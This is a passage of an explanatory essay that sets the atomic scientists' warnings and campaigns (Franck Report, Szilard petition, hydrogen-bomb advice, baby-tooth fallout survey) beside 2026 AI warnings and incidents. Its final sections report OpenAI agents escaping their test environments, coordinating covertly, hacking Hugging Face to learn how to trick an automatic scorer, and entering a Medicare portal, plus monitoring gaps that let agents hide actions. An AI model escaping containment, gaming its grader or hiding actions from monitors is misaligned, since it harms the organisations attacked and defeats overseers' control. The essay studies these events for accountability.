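Von Hippel objects that the panel had to answer the wrong question. The Interim Committee had asked whether a demonstration could be as effective as bombing cities in making Japan surrender, and had ignored the lesson the Soviet Union would draw from a surprise attack. But the panel did consider Franck's concern about international relations and came to the opposite conclusion. In its reply, it sided with colleagues who believed that military use would improve the prospects for peace. Still, because of how the question was framed, supporters of a demonstration had to show that it would probably end the war, while supporters of bombing didn't have to show that it wouldn't start an arms race.

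The government took the panel's advice on using the bomb more seriously than its advice on telling allies. The Interim Committee agreed on 21 June that Truman should raise the subject of the bomb with Stalin at the Potsdam conference in July. Truman told him only that the United States had a powerful new weapon. Oppenheimer thought this was "carrying casualness rather far".

The public first got to read the Franck Report in 1946, in a version censored by the Army. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, found that some of the deleted passages were purely political. The censors had typed and inked over one sentence so heavily that he had to examine the original to decipher it. The sentence appears to say that early unannounced use of the bomb might make other nations see the United States as "a nascent Germany".

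### Szilard's petition

In spring 1945 Szilard tried to reach Truman through James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, but Byrnes refused to pass on his memorandum. In July Szilard wrote a petition instead. Szilard (1945), in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, reminded colleagues that people condemned Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes. He thought the project's scientists would have less excuse for keeping quiet.

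Szilard toned the petition down over several drafts. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, no longer opposed every use of the bomb. Szilard and 69 co-signers in Chicago asked Truman not to use it unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, they wanted him to weigh his moral responsibilities before deciding.

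The petition didn't spread far beyond Chicago. At Oak Ridge, many scientists were willing to sign, but the authorities stopped them because the petition implied that a usable bomb existed. Edward Teller planned to collect signatures at Los Alamos until Oppenheimer told him that scientists had no business applying political pressure, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Oppenheimer had advised the government to use the bomb a month earlier. Many other workers couldn't have signed, because the project hadn't told them what they were making.

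General Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, Colonel Kenneth Nichols. Nichols passed it to Groves, and Groves didn't send it to Stimson's office until August. Stimson was still abroad, an assistant filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it.

The petition would probably have made little difference even if Truman had seen it. On 26 July the Allies published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, and Japan did not accept them. Truman could have claimed that this met the petition's main condition, although the declaration didn't mention the atomic bomb or say what would happen to the emperor. The scientists also disagreed among themselves. In a July poll of 150 at the Chicago laboratory, 46 percent favoured a military demonstration in Japan, with another chance to surrender before full use of the weapon.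 Both opponents and supporters of bombing a city could cite this result, because it was unclear what a military demonstration would involve.

Officials may have punished some signers of the petition for their protest. They later drew up lists that classed each signer as "Important" or "Not Important" and often noted when the person had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition and examined the lists, thinks it reasonable to conclude that officials used the lists to retaliate. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says that few signers continued in weapons work after the war. Many couldn't get security clearance, but others didn't want to build weapons.

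### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The Commission's advisers were better placed than Szilard to be heard. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, was an official body with access to secret information, and the Commission had asked for its opinion. Eight of its nine members (Seaborg was in Europe) met on 29 and 30 October 1949, two months after the first Soviet test, to consider a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, or "super".

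The committee wanted to produce more fissile material and develop atomic bombs for the battlefield. It also thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. Such a bomb would have no inherent limit on its power, because designers could always add more deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. It would be too large for purely military targets, and using it would kill vast numbers of civilians. All eight opposed an all-out effort to build it, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise.

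Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted an unqualified promise not to build the bomb. They called it a potential "weapon of genocide" and said that it should never be produced. They didn't think an American programme would deter the Soviet Union from building its own. If the Soviets ever used one, they argued, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with atomic bombs. They thought American restraint might show that some limits on war were possible.

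Fermi and Isidor Rabi used even stronger language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they wanted the United States to invite other nations to pledge not to develop it, and to decide what to do only after seeing the Soviet response. They thought the pledge would not need inspectors, because the United States would very probably detect another country's test. They also thought its atomic bombs would protect it in the meantime.

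The Commission voted three to two against the hydrogen bomb, according to Coffey's *Building the hydrogen bomb*. Senator Brien McMahon, who supported the bomb, then read the report aloud to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces. They recommended in favour of the bomb, and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson sent their recommendation directly to Truman. The Chiefs also complained that the scientists had no business suggesting strategy, according to *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*. The scientific panel had said something similar about itself in 1945, but nobody had treated that as a reason to reject advice to use the bomb.

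Truman had already made up his mind when he met Johnson and two other advisers on 31 January 1950. He asked, "What the hell are we waiting for?" and the meeting ended after seven minutes. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) said only that the Commission would "continue its work" on atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books. He had complained of being "blitzed" by the military, but History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* suggests he never had much doubt about the decision. The Soviet test, the communist victory in China and Klaus Fuchs's confession had all put him under pressure to look tough.

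Coffey thinks the advice would have made no real difference even if Truman had accepted it, because the Soviet Union would eventually have built a hydrogen bomb and the United States would have followed. York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, judged that the committee was basically right. The United States tested its bomb three years before the Soviet Union tested a similar one, and it had a large stock of atomic bombs in the meantime, so it could probably have tried Fermi and Rabi's proposal without much risk. The proposal had little chance of success, though. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

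### Oppenheimer's hearing

In December 1953 the Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. Nichols, who had handled Szilard's petition in 1945 and was now the Commission's general manager, signed the letter of charges. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's past communist associations, but they also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

At the 1954 hearing, Oppenheimer tried to suggest that the committee's opposition had not been absolute. The opposing lawyer, Roger Robb, reminded him of its statement that a super bomb should never be produced. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports that Oppenheimer had to admit the committee had opposed the programme itself, not just a crash effort. Because his advice was secret, he couldn't have built public support for it in 1949, but Robb could still use it to discredit him five years later.

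The Commission revoked Oppenheimer's clearance in June 1954. The majority said they attached no importance to his opinions in the 1949 debate, but Los Alamos National Laboratory counts his opposition among the real grounds and says the decision had nothing to do with any breach of security. In 2022, 55 years after his death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision. In *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022), she called it the result of a "flawed process" that had broken the Commission's own rules. Any adviser who watched the hearing could see that unwelcome advice might later be taken as evidence of disloyalty.

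### Why the warnings failed

Szilard's petition came too late and never reached the president. Bohr was early enough and met both Roosevelt and Churchill, but they misunderstood him and then distrusted him. Franck's committee had to compete with four scientists who had more influence, and the question under discussion favoured those scientists' view. The advisers in 1949 had time, access and a broad question, and they agreed that a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb would be wrong. They still failed, so these advantages weren't enough.

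One earlier warning from scientists had succeeded. In 1939 Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, which Szilard had helped to write, warned that Germany might build an atomic bomb. It led to the first government committee on uranium, although the science was less certain than in 1949 and the government was slow to act. Fear of a rival helped Einstein's case because he was asking the government to keep up with an enemy. The same fear hurt the later warnings, which asked the government to hold back and trust that the Soviet Union would do the same, or that it wouldn't matter if it didn't.

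Secrecy made it harder for scientists inside the programme to change its course, because they couldn't appeal to the public. The 1949 advisers saw this problem and asked the government to declassify enough about the hydrogen bomb for a public statement. But openness might not have led the government to follow their advice. Mian and colleagues cite polling in which more than 80 percent of Americans approved of the atomic bombing of Japan. Voters alarmed by the Soviet test might have pushed the government to build a hydrogen bomb even faster.

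### Warnings from AI companies

AI researchers can take their warnings straight to the public. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, said he had left Google to speak more freely about the dangers. Later that month, hundreds of experts and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, warning about their own products, whereas Groves had tried to keep his scientists' warnings from the president.

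In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously. They said that AI companies knew much more about the risks than they were required to disclose, and that confidentiality agreements kept employees from disclosing it themselves. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbade criticism of the company over risks, and to set up a way for employees to report concerns anonymously to directors, regulators and outside experts. They also asked for protection for employees who went public after other methods had failed.

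Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 to speak out. He wrote on X that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out. He said companies kept going because they were in a race and hadn't really absorbed the stakes. Evan Hubinger, whom Nautilus describes as Anthropic's head of alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), agreed with him publicly without resigning. Hubinger put the risk that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said nobody yet had a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, put the risk from superintelligence at about 50 percent.

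On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that he proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, the one measure it could adopt alone. Within days Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, so the essay had some effect on a competitor.

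The White House was less receptive. When an interviewer asked Kelly Loeffler, who runs the Small Business Administration, whether the government was also worried that AI might wipe out humanity in the next ten years, she answered that "we are in a race with China" and that the administration wanted to manage AI responsibly, according to Nautilus. By 14 September President Trump had rejected calls for guardrails, saying that the only one AI needed was a strong, smart president, according to Axios. Two weeks later he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord suggests that the warnings and the incidents had made it harder to do nothing, but companies can ignore it without penalty.

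Loeffler's answer resembles the case for the hydrogen bomb. She was asked about a danger from the technology itself and replied with a danger from a foreign competitor. Someone who accepts that China is a serious rival still needs to know whether racing makes an accident more likely. The advisers in 1949 had at least considered both dangers in the same report.

### Classification, equity and whistleblower law

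In 1945 a scientist who gave the Franck Report to a newspaper would have risked prosecution under the Espionage Act, as a notice on the report's first page warned. After Japan surrendered, the Manhattan District, the Army office that ran the bomb project, wrote to Szilard that the limits on releasing information still applied.

An AI researcher usually risks a lawsuit or a financial loss instead. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later signed the "Right to Warn" letter, refused to make the promise although he believed this would cost his family about 85 percent of its wealth. After the story came out, OpenAI apologised and released former employees from the promise. Coxon also gave up equity, according to NDTV, by leaving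 Anthropic before it vested.

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that someone has broken the law, so they are of little use when the danger is legal. A California law in force since January 2026 protects employees of frontier developers who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company hasn't broken any law. But it covers only staff whose job includes handling the most serious safety incidents, and they have to report to the authorities or to suitable people within the company. It doesn't protect a general warning on X, and it would be difficult to describe Coxon's fears about the end of the decade as a specific danger.

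Manhattan Project scientists could tell officials exactly what they knew but couldn't tell the public anything. Many AI researchers can say publicly how frightened they are, but they can't publish the internal test results that frightened them, so their warnings may get plenty of attention and still be hard to evaluate.

### Hype, self-interest and evidence

Critics doubt the warnings partly because they go beyond the evidence. Nobody has measured the probability of extinction, so Hubinger's and Irving's figures rest on judgement. Franck's committee had a firmer basis for its warning, since physicists could calculate roughly how large an area a bomb would destroy. AI systems have deceived people and evaded controls in tests, which supports part of the researchers' argument, but a great deal more would have to go wrong before an AI system could kill everyone. Some researchers, including Yann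 LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, don't think today's language models will even lead to human-level intelligence.

Other critics suspect that AI companies issue warnings out of self-interest. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, argued in 2023 that large companies were encouraging fear of extinction to obtain rules that would burden their open-source competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to capture its regulators. A company that warns that its product is dangerously powerful also advertises that power to customers.

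This suspicion is reasonable about executives, who may hope to gain from the rules they propose. It is much less convincing about Kokotajlo or Coxon, who gave up money to speak, or Hinton, who no longer works for an AI company. Sincere people can still be wrong, particularly if they have spent years among colleagues who share their fears. But a warning isn't false just because the person giving it has something to gain. Franck's committee wanted freedom for peaceful atomic research, in which its members had an obvious stake, but it forecast the arms race accurately.

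That forecast was useful because it included dates and reasons that officials could check as events unfolded. A 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade is harder to check, because the world will most likely survive even if the estimate is correct. Researchers could make their warnings easier to judge by also predicting what should happen first, such as which controls the next models will evade and by when. To do that well, they would often need to cite confidential results, and the California law doesn't protect researchers who publish them.

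## How did public information change nuclear policy?

During the war, secrecy kept the atomic scientists' warnings inside the government. After Hiroshima, the scientists could tell the public some of what they knew, and they did so in two campaigns. In 1945 and 1946 they fought a bill they thought would leave the Army in charge of atomic energy. From the mid-1950s they publicised the radioactive fallout from bomb tests, with help from children who donated their milk teeth.

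### The May–Johnson bill

After the war Congress had to decide who would run the plants and laboratories that the Army had built. War Department lawyers drafted a bill, and Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it on 3 October 1945. The bill would have given a part-time commission broad power over nuclear research and left daily operations to an administrator and a deputy, both of whom could be serving officers. Anyone who broke the security rules could have gone to prison for ten years. May held one day of hearings, on 9 October, at which General Groves and Vannevar Bush testified in favour of the bill.

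The younger scientists feared that the bill would put even university research under military secrecy, according to von Hippel. But three senior scientists, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence, signed a letter urging Congress to pass it quickly. Herbert Anderson, who had measured graphite with Fermi in 1940, wrote to a colleague that he thought these men had been duped. After protests, May held another day of hearings, and Anderson and Szilard testified against the bill.

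Scientists at Chicago, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had meanwhile formed associations and sent representatives to Washington. Within a month the representatives had opened a small office staffed by volunteers and founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists. Members of Congress and journalists were eager to meet them. Few people in Washington understood atomic energy, and neither party had a settled position on it, so a senator could take a physicist's advice without going against his party.

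These scientists learned what they were free to say from the Smyth Report, the government's published account of the Manhattan Project. Groves's foreword warned of penalties for disclosing anything more, so a physicist who repeated only what was in the report could explain the bomb to a legislator or a church group without asking the Army's permission. Because the Army had kept the sites apart during the war, many scientists also learned from the report what their colleagues elsewhere had been doing. Princeton University Press eventually sold more than 120,000 copies.

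In December 1945 Hyman Goldsmith and Eugene Rabinowitch, who had written most of the Franck Report, started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in Chicago. It gave scientists a place to argue about policy in public. To reach people who would never read it, the Federation helped set up the National Committee on Atomic Information, a group of about sixty labour, religious, educational and civic organisations. The Federation had only about 2,500 members as late as 1948, while these organisations had millions between them, as well as their own meetings and newsletters. The committee supplied them with speakers and pamphlets.

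By the end of 1945 the May–Johnson bill had stalled. On 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced an alternative, with five full-time commissioners and no exemption allowing serving military officers to hold the job. He presented the choice between the bills as one between military control and civilian control, in which a civilian agency would have authority over nuclear technology. This exaggerated the difference, because the May–Johnson bill had also provided for a kind of civilian control, but it framed the issue in a way that voters could have an opinion about without knowing any physics.

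The best evidence that public pressure mattered comes from March 1946, when Senator Arthur Vandenberg persuaded McMahon's committee to add a military board with the right to review much of the new commission's work. The Federation and its allies protested, tens of thousands of letters reached the committee, and within three weeks Vandenberg agreed to limit the board to military applications of atomic energy.

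The scientists also had help from the White House. Truman's advisers disliked the May–Johnson bill because it would have made the commissioners hard for a president to remove, and by February 1946 Truman openly supported an all-civilian commission. He might have blocked the bill even without the scientists' campaign. But May had wanted to rush it through in October 1945, before Truman changed his mind, and the scientists helped prevent that.

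### Civilian control and stricter secrecy

The scientists got the civilian commission but not the openness they wanted. In February 1946 Americans learned that a Soviet embassy clerk had defected in Canada and that the authorities there had arrested 22 people. Groves told senators that a British physicist had passed information about the Manhattan Project to Soviet agents. McMahon's committee then toughened the section of his bill called "Dissemination of Information" and renamed it "Control of Information".

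The scientists had objected to ten-year prison sentences in the May–Johnson bill, but they helped to pass the McMahon Act (the Atomic Energy Act of 1946), which in its final form had harsher penalties. The Act made weapons information automatically secret and allowed courts to impose the death penalty for disclosing it with intent to injure the United States.

The Act also stopped the United States from sharing restricted information with Britain and Canada, which had contributed people and technology to the wartime project. Britain went on to build its own bomb. Roosevelt had promised Churchill that the United States and Britain would keep cooperating, but the Senate, including the legislators in charge of atomic energy, had never seen the agreement. McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no McMahon Act if the Senate had seen it.

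The Federation's influence faded quickly. Von Hippel says public interest subsided and the scientists returned to research and teaching. The Federation's next aim, international control of atomic energy, needed Soviet consent, which letters to Congress could not obtain. The scientists also found they were not very good at explaining themselves to people with no background in physics, and they rarely agreed with the public relations agencies they consulted. Some local members concluded that they had failed because the public hadn't understood them.

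After the first Soviet test and Klaus Fuchs's confession, the FBI put scientists who favoured agreements with the Soviet Union under heavy surveillance. The Federation went into decline and revived only in 1970. It had also lost the advantage the Smyth Report had given it, because the McMahon Act helped keep the important facts about the hydrogen bomb secret.

### Fallout from Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Bravo at Bikini, an atoll in the Pacific. It exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT. The wind blew in an unexpected direction and carried fallout, the radioactive debris of the explosion, to the inhabited atoll of Rongelap and to a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. Many of Rongelap's children later developed thyroid tumours, and its people eventually abandoned the atoll.

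Von Hippel says the United States hushed up what had happened to the islanders. It couldn't do the same with the fishermen, who sailed home to Japan with severe radiation sickness and a radioactive catch. One of them died. Japanese scientists analysed ash from the boat, and Joseph Rotblat used their results to work out part of the bomb's secret design. Much of Bravo's energy came from the fission of ordinary uranium, which explained why it had produced so much fallout.

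Roughly half the radioactivity from large American and Soviet tests rose into the stratosphere and came down slowly all over the world, so even families far from a test site could have some of it in their kitchens.

### The baby-tooth survey

Strontium-90, a product of fission, has a half-life of about 30 years. It fell with the rain on pasture, cows ate the grass, and people drank the milk. Because strontium behaves chemically much like calcium, the body deposits it in places that include bones and teeth. Bone renews itself throughout life, but the mineral in a tooth changes little once the tooth has formed. A baby tooth is therefore a record of how much strontium-90 reached a child before birth and in infancy. When the tooth falls out about seven years later, about 85 percent of the strontium-90 remains (0.5^(7/30)). The child no longer needs the tooth, so a laboratory can get it for free.

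The biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed an international collection of milk teeth in 1958. That December the Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and other citizens in St. Louis, began a tooth survey with the dental schools of the city's two universities. Louise Reiss, a doctor, ran the survey. Schools, dentists, churches and libraries gave out forms for recording when the child was born, where the mother had lived during pregnancy and whether she had breastfed. A child who sent in a tooth received a badge. The survey had collected about 320,000 teeth when it ended in 1970.

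A single tooth contained very little strontium-90, so the laboratory combined teeth from children born at about the same time. Reiss published the first results in *Science* in November 1961, showing that the amount in teeth had risen among children born in the first half of the 1950s. Later measurements showed about 50 times as much in the teeth of St. Louis children born in 1963 as in the teeth of those born in 1950.

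The fifty-fold increase could not have influenced the 1963 test ban, because children born that year didn't begin to lose their teeth until about 1969. Before the treaty, the survey had produced only early results, but it had already persuaded many parents to think about fallout. A mother filling in the form had to consider what she had eaten and drunk while pregnant.

The Atomic Energy Commission had found strontium-90 in people before the survey did. It had been measuring the isotope in human bone since 1953 under Project Sunshine, a programme that obtained the bodies of babies and other people, in many cases without their families' consent. The Commission later published some of its results. But it also made the bombs, so people who didn't trust its reassurances had good reason to want measurements from somebody else.

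### Pauling and the arithmetic of small risks

In 1957, after giving a speech in St. Louis, the chemist Linus Pauling launched a petition to end nuclear testing. He and his allies collected signatures from about 11,000 scientists. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed him and asked whether communists had helped. He refused to name the people who had gathered signatures.

The petition made it hard to claim that only a few cranks were worried, but it couldn't show how many people fallout would harm. Neither could the teeth, which showed exposure but not illness. Pauling and, separately, Andrei Sakharov in the Soviet Union estimated that carbon-14 from the bombs would cause millions of cases of serious harm to health as it decayed over thousands of years. Carbon-14 forms when neutrons from a bomb strike nitrogen in the air, and its half-life is more than 5,000 years.

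Estimates of the cancers caused by nuclear testing multiply a very small risk by a very large number of people. If testing gave everyone a one-in-a-million chance of cancer (an invented figure), it would cause 3,000 cancers among three billion people, roughly the world's population in 1960. No doctor could tell which cancers the tests had caused. The calculation also assumes that risk is proportional to dose even at tiny doses, which nobody could prove.

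Edward Teller, who wanted testing to continue, said that fallout was about as dangerous to a person as being an ounce overweight. He was describing the risk to one person, while Pauling was describing the total harm worldwide, so both could have been roughly right. They also disagreed about the value of the tests. Teller thought they made the United States safer, and if he was right, a small risk from fallout was worth taking.

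### Why the tests went underground

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958 without signing a treaty. In 1961 Khrushchev decided to resume. Sakharov told him that most of the planned large tests were unnecessary, and by Sakharov's account Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to such people (von Hippel). The Soviet Union then carried out the largest explosion in history, and the United States soon resumed testing in the atmosphere. Seven years of public concern about fallout had not prevented another round of tests.

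The Cuban Missile Crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war in October 1962. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The crisis probably explains the timing, because it left Kennedy and Khrushchev looking for a way to reduce the danger. It explains less well why they banned the tests that spread fallout but allowed underground tests, which can improve a weapon just as atmospheric tests can.

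The campaign against nuclear fallout is part of the explanation for the 1963 test ban treaty. When Kennedy presented the treaty on television that July, he used the campaign's argument to win support for it from the public and the Senate. He said the number of children with bone cancer and leukaemia might seem statistically small, but that fallout was not a natural health hazard.

There were also practical reasons to leave out underground tests. Governments could detect explosions in the atmosphere from far away, but they might have needed inspectors to tell an underground test from an earthquake, and the Americans and Soviets couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. And the armed forces could accept a treaty that let them keep developing weapons. Kennedy also hoped the treaty would make it harder for more countries to acquire the bomb.

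The campaign probably influenced what the treaty banned more than it helped the two sides reach an agreement. Without it, a president would have had less reason to care where the tests took place. But the campaign might have gone on much longer if there had been no crisis and no version of the ban that restricted the military only slightly.

The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. France and China, which hadn't signed, tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Still, strontium-90 levels fell once the largest programmes moved underground. People had less reason to worry about what was in their milk, and the movement against testing lost much of its support. The treaty had reduced the harm that families could see in laboratory reports, but the arms race continued.

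Fallout suited a public campaign because it spread beyond the Commission's control. A dental school could measure it without official permission, and nearly every household had some reason to care about the result. In 1945, by contrast, the Federation had depended on what the government chose to publish.

### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face?

Once a developer releases an AI model, outsiders can test it, and economists can look for its effects in figures on jobs or wages. Neither group can study an unreleased model, although it may already be doing harm.

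In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack. One was a research prototype that the company never meant to release, so outsiders had not been able to test it. The models had no direct access to the internet, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with program packages and used it to get online. Between 11 and 13 July a large group of these AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

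Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. The company first tried to analyse them with commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack code, so it used an open-weight model on its own computers. Hugging Face could tell from the logs what the agents had done, but not whose they were. It said it didn't know which model was responsible, and reported the matter to the police.

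At first, OpenAI also didn't know that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) adds that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked.

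OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. This may be true of the alert on 19 July, but by then Hugging Face had stopped the attack and disclosed it publicly. OpenAI had also missed earlier opportunities. Jackson and Ford (2026) write in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that an internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

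In both the *Lucky Dragon* and Hugging Face cases, the harm reached people who noticed it and were free to speak, so those responsible couldn't decide alone whether the public would hear about it. But Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security team, and most organisations an agent might attack are less well equipped.

### The Medicare intrusion

The Australian government, for example, didn't notice when an OpenAI agent broke into a government web portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system. The agent was researching medical spending when it got in on 18 June 2026, or early on 19 June in Australia, and it retrieved some files that weren't public. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that ministers considered the effects minor.

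OpenAI discovered the intrusion while checking old records after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out, in order, the emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament that record what happened next.

| Date (2026, Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the intrusion internally by this date |
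| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears about it |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

The public learned of the intrusion about fourteen weeks after it happened. OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts first, but had since learned that it was better to notify people with partial information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

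Officials were also slow to tell the public. On 18 September the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. In November the government released a review's recommendations but withheld its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). One recommendation was to consider making companies report such incidents.

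By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. To find these incidents, it was searching about 50 petabytes of data with some 7,000 specialised chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. No one else could have done this search, because only OpenAI had the records. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had looked for similar intrusions into Australian government systems and found none. A family that doubted the Commission's figures in 1960 could send a tooth to St. Louis for testing, but Australians have to take Anthropic's word for its findings.

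OpenAI's notifications count in its favour. It reported a breach that it could have kept quiet about and that Australia might never have noticed. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that the company alerted the state of New South Wales to a later incident within 48 hours. But companies that expect public anger whenever they disclose an incident may look less hard for others, or take longer to describe them.

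### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited three researchers to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms on which they worked.

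They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' written reasoning. From these they concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

Wijk and colleagues also corrected OpenAI's explanation. The company had said in July that the models were trying to steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the automatic scorer into accepting answers they hadn't earned. Hiding the answers more carefully wouldn't have removed the main reason for the attack, which matters for preventing another one.

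The investigators spent six days at OpenAI instead of the two first planned. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, which excluded earlier incidents in training, and its own investigation was out of scope. It could remove any non-public information from their report, although they said they had noted any removal that mattered to their conclusions. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, because there was far too much material for three people to read.

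Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the investigators warned their reliance on AI could weaken the findings. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said the models doing the analysis were "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning (The Indian Express, *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*).

The investigators also admitted that, while drafting and editing, they had kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. They stood by their conclusions, and it was candid of them to mention the pressure. The dentists in St. Louis didn't face this pressure because they could keep collecting teeth without the Commission's goodwill.

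METR has since set out what a fuller investigation should establish, including whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work (The Decoder). In November OpenAI announced that METR and three other research groups would assess its internal models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that their access falls well short of the "employee-like access" Sam Altman had promised in September. Apollo Research, for instance, will spend four months inside the company, much longer than the July investigators had, but OpenAI can withhold information and choose which staff Apollo interviews.

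### The pauses that followed

The incidents changed how OpenAI worked. OpenAI says that immediately after the Hugging Face attack, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then resumed this work gradually under tighter controls. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused some training for two weeks, which Fortune (2026) called the company's first pause in AI development over safety.

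OpenAI took the August measures partly because of the attack and partly because it had found that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might pose critical cybersecurity risks (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). It might have paused for Astra alone, although the attack had shown that hacking by its models was a real danger. That same month, Anthropic argued that it could manage its own models' risks without a pause.

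On about 20 September, another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company set teams of agents to look for ways out of its test environments, repaired the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October.

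Fallout became a public issue in 1954, and the treaty came nine years later. OpenAI acted within days or weeks, partly because it needed nobody else's agreement. It could also decide alone when to start again, just as Khrushchev ended the voluntary halt to testing in 1961. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)).

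## Who judged the safety of nuclear power, and who should judge AI's?

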